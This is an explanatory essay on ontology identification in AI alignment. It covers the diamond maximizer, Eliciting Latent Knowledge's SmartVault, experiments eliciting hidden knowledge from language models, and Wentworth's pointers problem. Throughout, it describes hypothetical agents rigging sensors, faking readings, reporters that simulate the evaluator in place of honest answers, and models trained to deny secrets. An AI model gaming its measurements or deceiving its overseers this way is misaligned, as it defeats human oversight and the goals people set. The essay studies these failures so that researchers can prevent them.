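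Testing whether a material scratches glass doesn't rule out any of them either. The Mohs scale ranks materials by which can scratch which, and ordinary glass is about 5.5. A sapphire plate, at 9, would be a better test, because diamond and moissanite scratch it and cubic zirconia does not.

The thermal probe, which measures how quickly a stone carries heat away from the probe's tip, also rules out cubic zirconia. Moissanite passes because its thermal properties overlap with those of diamond. The original three tests therefore leave two candidates, diamond and moissanite.

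A fourth test can separate them. The company that distributed moissanite also built an instrument that measures near-ultraviolet light passing through a stone. Diamond transmits this light and moissanite absorbs it. The instrument sounds for any material except moissanite, so by itself it would accept a piece of glass. Used after the thermal probe, it leaves only diamond:

{diamond, moissanite, zirconia} → {diamond, moissanite} → {diamond}

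No test of this kind would separate mined diamonds from laboratory-grown ones, which have the same chemical, physical and optical properties according to GIA's *What Are Simulated Diamonds?* (2016). A jeweler who cares about the difference has to add a condition about the stone's origin. The programmer of a diamond maximizer should leave that condition out, since nearly all the diamond she wants will be newly made.

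### When several materials fit, or none

Lewis says that a term names nothing if several things fill the role that defines it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had let the term name one of them without specifying which, and Lewis objects that the choice would be arbitrary. He thinks scientists can reasonably hope to avoid this situation. He claims only that in a good theory no second thing actually fills the role, even if one could.

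That hope is less reasonable for a maximizer. The thermal probe was a good test for diamond among clear gemstones until a company learned to grow clear moissanite. An agent that wanted to fill the role with as few resources as possible would search for such materials, including ones nobody had made. Under Lewis's strict rule, "diamond" would name nothing once a second material fitted the role, so a single crystal of moissanite could reduce the agent's score to zero, and the agent would have a reason to stop anyone from making one.

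A role can also be too strict. Suppose the programmers add the popular belief that nothing can scratch a diamond. Diamond can scratch diamond, so nothing fills the role. Lewis suggests that when a theory is nearly right, its terms might name whatever fits it best, provided the fit is close enough. The role now has five conditions: the sapphire plate, the two instruments, the appearance test and this false one. Diamond fails one, moissanite two and cubic zirconia three, so diamond fits best. But this ranking weights every condition equally, and someone has to choose the weights and decide how close the fit must be.

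### Which cause of the picture

The agent receives the results of all these tests as data. Arbital suggests identifying diamonds as the causes of pictures of diamonds, which requires a world model with readable causal structure. But a picture has many causes: someone digs up a stone, someone else puts it on a table, the stone reflects light, a lens focuses the light, and a sensor converts it into an image file. Yudkowsky wants the agent to learn that "a certain proximal cause" of the data is the object in question, but the nearest cause of an image file is the electric charge on the camera's sensor.

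Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* illustrates this problem with an example in which two people teach an AI about strawberries. One puts objects on a pedestal in front of a webcam, and the other presses a button when she sees a strawberry there. The AI could learn the concept of a strawberry, but it could also learn "things from strawberry farms," "things that make the second person believe she sees a strawberry," or "whatever makes the button go down."

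Later links in the chain fit the labels better than earlier ones. In Arbital's example, the second person slips on a banana peel and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry. A rule about the button explains that label, but no fact about strawberries does.

Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 stones by pressing a button for each one she thinks is a diamond. She mistakes 12 good imitations for diamonds, and her finger slips 8 times. The rule "it is a diamond" gets 20 labels wrong, "she thinks it is a diamond" gets 8 wrong, and "the button goes down" gets none wrong. Specifying which of 1,000 labels is an exception takes about 10 bits, so listing the exceptions takes about 200, 80 and 0 bits. A learner that prefers the shortest total description will choose the button rule over the diamond rule unless the button rule takes at least 200 more bits to state. If the learner's model already contains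 the teacher and the button, referring to them may take only a few extra bits.

More data of the same quality makes this problem worse. With 100,000 labels and the same error rates, the diamond rule has 2,000 exceptions, which take about 17 bits each to encode, or about 34,000 bits in total. Perfect labels would remove the advantage of the later links, but all the rules would then fit equally well, and the learner's choice among them would depend on its prior.

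*Goal-concept identification*, Arbital's article on the wider problem, sets aside philosophical doubts about what a strawberry is, because people's sense of the word is good enough as long as nobody is deliberately trying to fool them. But an agent that learned the rule about the teacher's beliefs would be trying to fool the teacher.

### Altering the instrument

Even if the tests are well chosen, each reading depends on the instrument as well as the stone. Natural Diamonds' *Moissanite Engagement Rings vs Diamond Engagement Rings* warns that a low battery, a stone that is too hot or cold, or contact with a metal setting can affect a diamond tester. An agent could cause errors on purpose by rewiring the thermal probe to accept everything, replacing the sapphire plate with wax, and hanging a photograph in front of the camera. Adding tests makes cheating harder, but most of the effort comes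 at the start, because once the agent has rigged the instruments, it can pass more pebbles with almost no extra work.

Lewis's discussion of names suggests a partial remedy. He considers the name "the physical property detected by means of the instrument with catalog number 12345." The name may refer to fluorescence under ultraviolet light, but it would have referred to something else if the catalog had numbered its instruments differently. So we have to be careful when we use such a name to talk about other possible worlds, as an agent does whenever it compares plans.

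If "diamond" meant whatever would fill the role after a plan was carried out, the agent could change what counts as diamond by rigging the probe. An agent that searches by description could do much the same by adopting a cruder model. The designers should instead make "diamond" mean the material that fills the role now, with the instruments as they are. Rigging the probe to respond to pebbles would then gain the agent nothing, because pebbles don't set off the working probe today. But if the agent has already identified the wrong link in the causal chain, this definition makes the mistake permanent.

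### A simulator as the most probable cause

Even if the designers get the agent to care about whatever causes its pictures, the agent must still infer what that cause is, and a distant superintelligence might be able to influence the inference. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* credits Paul Christiano with noticing this difficulty.

The distant superintelligence runs many simulations of agents with the same experiences as our agent, so our agent cannot tell whether it is one of them. If it expects a million simulated copies and gives each the same weight as the original, it assigns a probability of 1,000,000/1,000,001 to being simulated. The most probable cause of its pictures is then a computation whose contents the simulator chooses. A simulator that wanted paperclips could generate the pictures of diamonds from records of paperclips,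 hoping that an agent pursuing "whatever causes these pictures" would make paperclips.

The harm comes from our agent's own reasoning about what a distant superintelligence would do, so no signal has to travel between them. The superintelligence has a motive to run the simulation because a modest amount of computation might gain it influence over everything our agent later controls. In Arbital's scenario, the agent must reason about where in the world its data come from. It must also expect distant superintelligences to care about events here, and to choose as though their decisions were linked to its predictions of them. Finally, its goal must depend on its beliefs about causes, as a goal defined as the cause of certain pictures does by design.

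AIXI-atomic came to believe in a giant computer because its physics was wrong, but this difficulty could arise even with correct physics. It matters mainly for the full version of the diamond problem, since the unreflective version leaves out such agents.

In the comments, Christiano objected to the name "Christiano's hack" because he thought others had seen the problem first, and a commenter traced the idea of manipulating an AI's beliefs with simulations to Rolf Nelson. The commenters also disagreed about how confident an agent would become that it was in a simulation. One argued that giving every copy equal weight is a failure of learning, and that an agent that had wrongly predicted this a hundred times should learn to stop. The reply was that simulating an early AI takes very little compute, so the superintelligence might really run a million copies. In that case the belief would not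 be an error, and a method for removing false beliefs would not remove it. Experience can't fully settle whether the agent is in a simulation, because a simulator could give its copies the same hundred corrections.

Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* proposes designing the first advanced AI never to think about aliens. But a capable agent would naturally consider them, for example when explaining why we see no other civilizations. A commenter thought it futile to keep sophisticated systems from thinking of scenarios that people can imagine. A more practical safeguard is to tie some controls directly to sensor input, so that a shutdown switch works whatever the agent believes about who pressed it. The diamond goal can't be defined by sensor input, because a photograph of a diamond could then satisfy it.

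### Varying the examples

The which-link problem has more promising fixes. The programmers could vary everything about the training examples except the property they mean. They could use many cameras, rooms and teachers, mix mined diamonds with laboratory-grown ones, and include moissanites that a laboratory has identified. They could also choose the stones at random, so that the labels don't depend on the intentions of the person laying them out. Then no single camera or mine would fit all the labels, and "what a teacher believes" would fit badly wherever the laboratory had overruled the teachers.

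Varying the training examples can't rule out the last link in the causal chain, which is the agent's own input. Every label must reach the agent as data, so all the positive examples share the input that marks them as positive, however much else varies. The programmers therefore also need a way to make the learner prefer causes earlier in the chain.

Agreement between different instruments might provide a way to define diamond. If a camera, a scratch plate and a thermal probe all give results typical of diamond, the obvious explanation is that a diamond is present. *Finding gliders in the game of life*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes a search for the "reason" behind particular correlations in a model's output, where the objects to be found are small moving patterns. For diamonds, the method would also have to distinguish agreement caused by a diamond from agreement caused by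 an agent that has rigged all three instruments.

Another approach is to forbid the learned concept from referring to the teacher or the button. Arbital warns that the learner may still encode the forbidden rule as a complicated set of properties of the object that happen to fool people. Limiting the concept's complexity could help, especially for diamond, whose repeating structure takes few bits to describe. But "clear, sparkling and good at conducting heat" is also a short description, and moissanite fits it. The limit therefore excludes a detailed model of the teacher's psychology more reliably than it excludes a simple list of the features she checks.

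Arbital also discusses conservatism, which means achieving the goal in ways that closely resemble the training examples. If an agent was trained to fetch strawberries and all the strawberries in its training examples came from one supermarket, it would go back to that supermarket. This might work for fetching one diamond, but not for turning a galaxy into diamond, which resembles no training example.

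### Asking instead of averaging

When two interpretations still fit, asking the programmers matters more than it did for carbon-14, because averaging scores across interpretations can lead to a very bad choice even if the agent is nearly sure of the right one. Suppose the agent gives 99 percent probability to "make diamonds" and 1 percent to "produce readings that indicate diamond." With the same resources, it could make either 1,000 diamonds, each of which also produces one reading, or a billion fake readings. The diamonds have an expected score of 1,000, while the fake readings have an expected score of 0.01 × 10⁹ = 10⁷, so the agent produces fake readings.

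The agent has to ask the teacher about cases it describes, because experiments would produce evidence for the wrong answer. If it makes an imitation good enough to fool the teacher and waits for her reaction, she presses the button. If it presses the button itself to see whether that counts, the resulting label also supports the rule about the button. A useful question would describe the case in advance, such as a crystal of silicon carbide that the teacher would mistake for diamond, and ask whether it should count.

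She can answer correctly only if the description mentions the silicon. An agent that had learned to describe stones from human judgments might leave it out, since a person looking at the crystal would see a diamond.

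## Training a model to report whether a diamond is there

Asking the teacher helps only if the agent's description includes the things she can't see. Christiano, Cotra and Xu made this a research problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in December 2021. They also used a diamond as their example.

### A vault with a camera

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond with many sensors and moving parts. Its owner can watch footage from a camera but can't operate the machinery, so an AI system operates it for her. The system contains a predictor, a trained model that takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts the video the camera would record next. People rate such videos, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted video they would rate highest.

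Some of those actions may swap the diamond for a convincing fake or tamper with the camera, much as AIXI could earn its reward with a photograph. To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after such a trick, the predictor has to model what the trick does, so its internal state should contain the information that the diamond is gone. Christiano and his co-authors want to train a second model, the reporter, to read that state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

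A reporter that honestly stated how much diamond a plan would produce could serve as the diamond maximizer's utility function. The vault question is easier because it concerns one familiar object and the report leaves out borderline cases, such as whether a stone made of carbon-14 is a diamond.

### Two reporters with the same training score

The obvious way to train a reporter is to ask it about scenes that a person can judge with confidence, and hope it also answers honestly about other scenes. At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training.

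Christiano and colleagues describe the direct translator and the human simulator by assuming that the predictor and the person both reason with networks of variables, like those in Arbital's example of a transparent prior. The person's network has a variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack." The predictor's network might instead have a variable for what occupies each point in space. The direct translator searches those points for the diamond and puts the result into the person's terms. The human simulator uses only the actions and the video, including the part the predictor is about to output, to compute what a person who saw them would believe.

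Direct translator: answer = T(z)

Human simulator: answer = H(v(z), a)

Here z is the predictor's internal state, T is the translation into human terms, v(z) is the video, a is the sequence of actions, and H is the conclusion a person would draw.

| What happens | In the training data? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | yes | there | there |
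| A robber carries it off in full view | yes | gone | gone |
| A robber leaves an obvious fake | yes | gone | gone |
| A robber leaves a perfect fake | no | gone | there |

Neither reporter makes an error on the first three rows, so training on them does not favor either one. Adding the last row would make things worse by favoring the human simulator. A person labeling that video would write "there," which counts as an error for the direct translator and a correct answer for the human simulator. "The button goes down" had the same advantage over "it is a diamond" in the example of the 1,000 labeled stones.

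Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove two theorems about this situation. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every agent that does as well as possible in training simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that has no preference among equally successful agents may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator.

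The second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because real training methods are more likely to produce some models than others that perform equally well, and they might happen to favor honest ones. Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. This makes the result stronger than it looks in another respect, because training can produce the simulator even when there is no ontology to identify. They leave open what an honest answer would be to a question about a variable with no counterpart in the agent's model.

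### Better labels

Christiano and his co-authors want a training method that works whatever form the predictor takes. They look for one by playing a game in which a builder proposes a method and a breaker describes a case where it would produce a dishonest reporter. The case must be possible but need not be likely. They set this standard because they fear that a method suited to human-level AI could fail soon afterward, before anyone had time to replace it.

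In one of the builder's proposals, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people who watch the video, and then supplies the labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gives the wrong answer, and training penalizes it, while the direct translator answers correctly.

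The breaker responds with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter matches every label the operator can supply. Later the AI finds an attack that depends on a fact about transistors no person knows, and even this observer sees nothing wrong.

The builder could use AI assistants to teach people more science. But gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a neural network to reduce its errors, may acquire some knowledge with much less computation than explaining it to people would take. The builder then proposes that people adopt whichever model of the world predicts the videos best, however a computer found it. The breaker replies that the best model may have no variable for a diamond or a robber, so a person using it could predict every pixel and still be unable to label the video.

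This is how the report's worst case becomes ontology identification. Christiano and his co-authors worried most about a messy model whose parts match no human abstraction at any level, and they thought existing language models might already be partly like this. In the terms of Yudkowsky's tutorial, their main concern was the unknown map. They did not expect the usual cause to be a break in physics like the one that defeated AIXI-atomic. They could not say whether ontology identification made up 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty.

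### Penalizing the wrong reporter

If labels can't distinguish the two reporters, training could favor one based on its structure. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person reasons, whereas the direct translator only needs to map the predictor's variables to the person's. The builder therefore suggests penalizing complexity.

The breaker answers that the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's model moves further from the person's. Suppose describing the person's reasoning takes 1,000,000 bits, and each layer between the two models, such as molecules, atoms or fields, adds 300,000 bits to the dictionary. With three layers, the direct translator takes 900,000 bits, which is shorter than the human simulator. With four, it takes 1,200,000 bits, so the human simulator gets the smaller penalty.

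The builder could also penalize reporters for reading late stages of the predictor's computation. If the predictor simulates events in sequence, an honest reporter can answer as soon as the simulation reaches the theft, while the human simulator has to wait for any later clue that a person might notice on the video.

In response, the breaker imagines a robber who first rigs the camera to show the diamond forever, and who will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is rigged, a person is certain to believe that the diamond is safe, even if the robber has not yet decided to steal it. A reporter can therefore answer as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that a person will think so. It receives a smaller penalty than the honest reporter, which cannot answer until it establishes whether the robber steals the diamond.

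All of the penalties failed, but Christiano and his co-authors thought that some of those based on computing time might work in a better combination. Christiano estimated about a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution exists. The Alignment Research Center's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, restates the task as distinguishing predictions in which the diamond remains in the vault from those in which it only appears to.

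### Can a small set of labels guarantee the right answer?

The 2022 Alignment Forum post whose discussion produced the mirror-imaged dog was a reply to the vault report. It examines what would follow if someone found an automatic method for identifying concepts. The method receives correct labels for a limited set of easy cases. It must produce a reporter that never answers yes when the correct answer is no, and that answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

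Such a method could run repeatedly. The first reporter's new yes answers are certain to be correct, so they can join the easy set, and the method can use the larger set to produce a second reporter. Combining the reporters is safe, because a yes from any of them is reliable. As long as somebody can keep training predictors whose internal computations are useful for the next round, the process could continue until a few labeled videos of a vault had settled whether "the diamond is in the vault" holds in every case, including situations nobody has imagined.

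The authors find this implausible because people extend their concepts according to their purposes. For example, the organizers of a paragliding event had separated licensed pilots from unlicensed ones when a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without a local license. The facts about him were clear, but the organizers still had to decide how to classify him, and they did so according to their goals. A reporter would need information about such goals to extend every concept correctly, or to recognize where to stop, but the labels contained only facts about where a diamond was. The authors call their argument informal and say they have not proved anything impossible.

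Several commenters replied that the guarantee is too strong, since no reporter can be completely certain. Even a small chance of error becomes dangerous with repetition. If each round's new labels are all correct with probability 0.99, independently of the other rounds, the chance that every round's labels are correct is 37 percent after 100 rounds and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000 rounds. One author suggested training separate reporters on camera, laser and microphone data and accepting only the answers on which they agree. But their errors would not be independent, because a good enough fake could fool all the instruments at once.

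Another commenter pointed out that a process can keep adding cases without reaching all of them. For instance, a method might handle slightly longer videos in every round but never learn to recognize a fake.

The most damaging objection is that the argument starts with cases in which the question has a definite answer, but its absurd conclusion depends on cases in which it doesn't. Nobody would have believed that the method could exist if the ambiguous cases had been included from the start. The conclusion is less absurd without them, because in many situations the diamond is plainly gone but no person could tell from the video, and those are the situations the vault's owner needs help with.

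The argument does count against expecting certainty from the reporter. Two possible worlds can agree on every easy case and differ on a hard one, so a reporter that must never be wrong has to answer no on the hard case. A commenter proposed that the reporter's confidence should instead fall as cases get further from the labeled ones, which removes the paradox, and another commenter agreed. The vault's owner would then have a useful reporter, but no guarantee that its answers are correct.

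### Does the problem arise in practice?

A different forum post argues that a wide range of alignment proposals have to deal with ontology identification somehow. Suppose researchers worked out exactly what people want and wrote it as a utility function. It would apply to situations as people describe them, while an AI system needs a function that applies to situations as its own model represents them:

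U_AI(s) = U_human(τ(s))

Here s is a state in the system's model, and τ translates it into human terms. When people train a system by rating videos of its behavior, they implicitly use a translation that maps each video to whatever a viewer believes is happening. This is the human simulator again.

A commenter asked for a concrete example in which thinking about this problem helps. Computer science has many theorems that seem to forbid useful things, such as the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which no learning method beats any other on average over all possible problems. Every successful learning system gets around these theorems, usually without its designers needing to think about them. Perhaps training will likewise produce the right translation by default.

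The post's author agreed that it might. But the no-free-lunch theorems cause little worry because people have seen learning generalize well in a huge number of cases, and the author knew of no comparable evidence about translation. As an example of a changed plan, the author said that a detailed scientific model of human irrationality had once seemed a possible way to recover what people want from their mistaken ratings. But the result would still have been in human terms, and a method that could translate it might as well be used on the vault directly.

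The same commenter had already pointed out that a model of irrationality could include the translation. Such a model could describe a person who approves of a faked video as wanting a real diamond but being biased toward videos that show one. This is a fair point about how to classify the problem, but somebody would still have to learn how the bias works, which requires knowing when the video is fake.

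### Tests on language models

Experiments can supply some of the missing evidence, because researchers can choose questions whose answers they know and hide those answers from the method they are testing. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) describes an early example by Mallen and Belrose, who trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then used only prompts without "Bob" to fit a probe, a simple formula that computes an answer from a model's internal activity. The probe could recover the correct answers even when "Bob" was present and the model's output was wrong, much as a direct translator would.

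Later tests were harder. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then tested whether it could judge solutions to school math problems. This is close to the original strategy for the vault, which was to train on easy questions. They also tested methods that use no labels.

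For each math problem, a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters had to pick the correct one of two solutions. The researchers chose one of the two at random and added a remark that a character agreed with it. This remark lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points for most methods. Extra punctuation changed most results by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The methods seem to pick up whatever is most prominent in the model, where a character's opinion is more prominent than punctuation or tense. This doesn't show that the methods had found a human simulator, because the character's remark was part of the prompt.

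Another test was more like the vault because failures were rare. The methods had to rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones when 99 or 100 percent of the task's unlabeled training examples were safe. The probe trained on number comparisons ranked a random pair correctly 87 percent of the time on a model with 70 billion parameters, but only 67 percent of the time on the smaller one. No other method exceeded 75 percent, where guessing would score 50. Training on easy questions can therefore transfer surprisingly far, but Canavan and colleagues found no method that was reliable across all their tests.

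Methods without labels also require the concept to be salient in the model already. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) includes a task designed to make its method fail, in which the better of two poems is defined as the one that mentions the sun. The method did no better than chance, because nothing in the model connects the sun with good poetry. A programmer's private decision to count only carbon-12 as diamond would be just as hard to find this way.

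Other researchers have trained models to hide something. In a first trial, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) recovered a secret word by questioning a model and by examining its internal activity. In a larger study that October, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three groups of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. The fact was a secret word to give hints about, a coded instruction to follow, or the user's gender. A smaller model, the auditor, tried to guess the secret.

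When the auditor worked from direct questions about the secret, the best methods used only the models' inputs and outputs, and they succeeded more than 90 percent of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender. A random guess about gender is right half the time, and the auditor had five guesses at the instruction. Methods that read internal activity also helped in those two settings, but less. For the secret word, nearly every method failed until the researchers combined methods.

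Cywiński and colleagues think internal methods did worse because a model can refuse a direct question without retrieving the secret. The vault's predictor would have to use the fact that the diamond is gone in order to predict the video. However, the secrets in these experiments were ordinary words and facts, and the auditor knew what kind of secret to look for. The successes show that an auditor can uncover a secret even when the model denies having it, but they provide little evidence about a predictor with no concept of diamond.

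Two proposals try to change the training itself. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes showing a language model evaluators of varying quality during training, then asking it in use for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The breaker could object that the model may learn to satisfy the most thorough human observer, who still misses the attack based on transistors. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a model that has to state the hidden variables in its reasoning in ordinary language and is penalized when the probabilities it states are inconsistent. People can then ask about those variables directly, but this covers only the knowledge the model can put into words, and the paper acknowledges that the problem is not fully resolved.

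## Human values as functions of latent variables

The SmartVault's reporter was supposed to translate a predictor's internal state into a person's terms, which leaves open what those terms refer to. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) addresses this by treating the person as an agent too, with her own world model and a utility function that applies to the things in it.

### A person as an agent with a causal model

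In Wentworth's simplified account, a person has a causal model, which is a network over a set of variables X like the networks in a transparent prior. She observes a few of the variables directly, such as the light reaching her eyes. Most are latent variables, such as trees, cars and other people's moods, which she can only infer. Even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

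She chooses her action by the rule

a* = arg max(a) E[u(X) | do(A = a)]

A stands for the variables she controls, a is a possible action, and a* is the one she picks. Her utility function u applies to a complete assignment of values to the variables, and E is its expected value under her model. "Do" marks something she brings about rather than something she learns. She should think a stone more likely to be a diamond if she learns that a jeweler keeps it in his safe, but if she puts a stone in the safe herself, she has no reason to change her mind about what it is made of.

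A person's model of the world can cover far more than she could ever think about because it uses lazy evaluation, a technique from programming. A program can store a rule that generates an infinite list and compute an entry only when it needs one. Similarly, if a person knows that cities contain people and that people can be happy or unhappy, her model includes the happiness of somebody in Mumbai whom she will never meet or think of.

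She never has to calculate her whole utility either. Suppose it is the sum Σᵢ f(Xᵢ), where Xᵢ is the happiness of person i, and her decision affects only person 3. Every other term is the same for both of her options, a and b, so

E[u | do(a)] − E[u | do(b)] = E[f(X₃) | do(a)] − E[f(X₃) | do(b)]

She can choose correctly while thinking only about person 3. In a later review of his own post, Wentworth suggests that people decide in roughly this way.

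### How things are and how they seem

Wentworth starts from two intuitions that are hard to reconcile. People care about how things are, not about their own estimates. A person wants her friends to be happy, not just to look happy to her. Yet her values apply to high-level things such as friends and trees, which are variables in her model of the world, rather than directly to the world's complete physical state, since people had values before anyone had heard of quantum fields.

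So u takes X as its argument, and X is defined only inside the model. She can calculate E[u(X)], her estimate of u(X). The estimate can be wrong only if u(X) has a true value, which requires the variables to have true values outside her head. Wentworth calls talk of values "actually being satisfied" a type error, the programmer's term for giving a function an input of the wrong kind.

Suppose she thinks a stone is equally likely to be diamond or glass, and her utility is 1 for diamond and 0 for glass. She believes that diamonds sparkle 90 percent of the time and glass 30 percent. By Bayes' rule,

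P(diamond | sparkles) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

P(diamond | dull) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.125

The stone is in fact a dull piece of glass. An assistant secretly treats the surface so that it sparkles. This raises her expected utility from 0.125 to 0.75 without adding any diamond. If the assistant had instead swapped the glass for an equally dull diamond, her true utility would have risen from 0 to 1, but her expected utility would have stayed at 0.125. An assistant that maximizes her expected utility will therefore treat the glass.

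If she had known about the treatment, she would have seen from her own model that this was a mistake. Treating the surface doesn't change what a stone is made of, so a stone that was dull beforehand still has a 0.125 chance of being diamond.

### Killings that stay out of the news

In Wentworth's opening case, an AI shows a person pictures from several possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one of them, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention. The AI doesn't yet know what matters to her, so it has no reason to point out the genocide, and she ranks that world about level with a peaceful one. She gives low ranks only to worlds where mass graves appear in news photographs. The AI may conclude that she wants the killings kept out of the news.

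One could ask her to rank the AI's actions instead of pictures of the results. This would work for the treated stone, but in general she would need enough processing power to trace every consequence and a model accurate enough to get them right. Her model would also need to be able to represent the actions. Wentworth doubts that a premodern thinker's model could represent genetic engineering, and programmers who knew only the physics of 1910 could not have judged a plan to fuse helium into carbon.

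The genocide example is not the best illustration of a problem about reference. Nobody doubts what it would mean for the people in that country to be alive or dead, so the failure comes from poor evidence, as when AIXI hung a photograph in front of its lens. Wentworth acknowledges that his explanation already assumes there is a real value that the estimate can get wrong.

### What a person's choices leave out

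A helper may not be able to learn all of a person's values by watching what she does. If she will never affect a certain stranger's happiness, it cancels out of every comparison she makes, so her choices can't show how much she values it. She may also never learn whether her own wishes were fulfilled. In his review, Wentworth gives the example of paying to have one's name etched on a plaque aboard a spacecraft leaving the solar system. A customer whose name was left off would never find out, even though she cared about it being there.

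A comment under the post shows that the difficulty extends to everything she can't observe. Let O be her observations, and define a new utility function

u′(O, A) = E[u(X) | O, A]

This function averages out the latent variables, and an agent that maximizes it behaves exactly like one that maximizes u. For stones that nobody has treated, u′ is 0.75 if the stone sparkles and 0.125 if it is dull. A person who wants diamonds and a person who values appearances at these rates would pay the same price for every stone. If an assistant had secretly tested the stones, the first person would want it to choose a dull diamond over sparkling glass and the second would want the opposite, but the assistant could not tell from their past behavior which person it was serving.

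Abram Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) discusses a related result by the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong, who showed that a learner that prefers simple explanations can still get a person's values exactly backward. Someone who wants diamonds and chooses well behaves like someone who hates diamonds and always chooses the worst option. The learner therefore needs some assumptions about people that it can't get from their behavior.

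### Trees and ghosts

The concept of a tree seems to refer to something in the world. Trees follow a pattern that recurs in many places, and examining one tells you something about the others. Wentworth expects that even an alien with a very different model could notice this. (Work on natural latents tries to state the conditions under which two models must share such a concept.)

In the opposite case, a person wants ghosts to be happy, but there are no ghosts. Some readers saw no difficulty in deciding what an AI should do for her, since without ghosts there is nobody to worry about. One commenter suggested that the AI could still do whatever would please ghosts if they existed. These answers seem adequate when ghosts are a minor concern, because the AI can still rank her options by her other values.

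Demski therefore makes the ghosts more important. In his version, nearly everyone tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and people explain honesty, diligence and the wrongness of killing relatives in terms of what the ghosts want. A person who learned that there were no ghosts could keep these values and drop the explanation. She could also abandon everything she had justified by the ghosts and keep only things like physical pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or she could try to work out what she would have come to value anyway.

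In Demski's last revision, she doesn't trust the way she would react, and would want to think carefully before anyone took it for her real values. So even if her beliefs already determine her reaction and a sufficiently good AI could predict it, the AI can't use the prediction until she has had help with the philosophy.

A reader replied that most people's values don't depend on a single variable. Someone who stopped believing in ghosts would go on protecting her family, because she cares about her family directly. The reader is probably right, so Demski's community is an extreme case. But the reply is less reassuring if an AI's model leaves out many of the things people care about, not only ghosts.

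### The helper's dilemma

An AI that plans with the person's own model of the world inherits that model's mistakes and may fail to bring about what she wants. If it plans with a better model, the variables in her utility function may not exist in that model. Improving the AI doesn't remove this dilemma, because designers can choose the AI's model but not the person's.

The pointers problem is to find out which functions of which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to a person's latent variables, if any do. Wentworth also asks what "correspond" means, and how to turn the correspondence into an objective for an AI. The LessWrong wiki's entry on the problem describes the missing item as a function from the chair in a model to the chair in the world. If Y stands for the variables in the helper's model and b for one of its actions, the helper should maximize

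E[u(g(Y)) | do(B = b)]

using its own probabilities, where g, like τ in the vault discussion, translates its variables into hers. In the stone example, g might return "diamond" for a certain lattice of carbon atoms. A helper that was 99 percent sure it had found this lattice in a dull stone would score the stone at 0.99, where the person's own estimate is 0.125. She would get the benefit of its better knowledge and still get what she wanted.

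This is called the pointers problem because latent variables feel like things in the world to the person who has them, as if each variable pointed at an object. Wentworth argues that without some account of what the variables point at, it isn't clear what learning a person's values would mean. He compares the task to learning to imitate a text-search program without any access to text.

### A fixed ontology with room for discoveries

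A review published with *The Pointers Problem* describes the problem as one of translating a utility function from the user's model into the AI's. The reviewer thought the question was important but not very new, since de Blanc had asked nearly the same thing about a single agent that changes its mind. The reviewer thought the main omission was that people learn. A person doesn't have one fixed model, so her utility function must apply to every hypothesis she might come to believe.

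The reviewer proposes a way to arrange this. The user has a basic ontology, a model with a set of states and a reward r for each, which leaves many of the probabilities open. Every detailed hypothesis comes with a map ι from its own states to the basic ones, and the reward of a detailed state s is

r(ι(s))

For diamonds, the basic states could be "diamond" and "not diamond." An atomic hypothesis would map lattices of type-6 atoms to "diamond," and a nuclear hypothesis would do the same for lattices of nuclei with six protons. The map must also be consistent with change over time. If the nuclear hypothesis predicts that a fire will destroy the lattice, the basic ontology must allow "diamond" to become "not diamond" in a fire.

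This gives a precise meaning to a goal that carries over when the physics changes, but somebody still has to supply ι for each hypothesis. The consistency requirement rules out only some bad maps. For example, if the basic ontology barely constrains how diamonds behave, a map that counts glass as diamond could also satisfy it. The reviewer leaves open what such an agent could learn when its observations can't distinguish two hypotheses. Ghosts also remain difficult because the basic ontology never changes, so a hypothesis without ghosts fits only if that ontology already includes a state with no ghosts.

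### Should the person choose the translation?

Demski, whose earlier posts gave Wentworth the name "pointers," objects to looking for a correspondence from outside. He argues that how to resolve a pointer depends on the preferences of the person who has it. His example is depression, which people talk about as one hidden condition that causes many symptoms, but which many psychologists regard as a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. With five symptoms, the second account needs ten links, one for each pair, while a hidden cause needs only five. A mind with limited capacity might prefer the hidden cause for that reason alone, and then come to care about getting rid of it.

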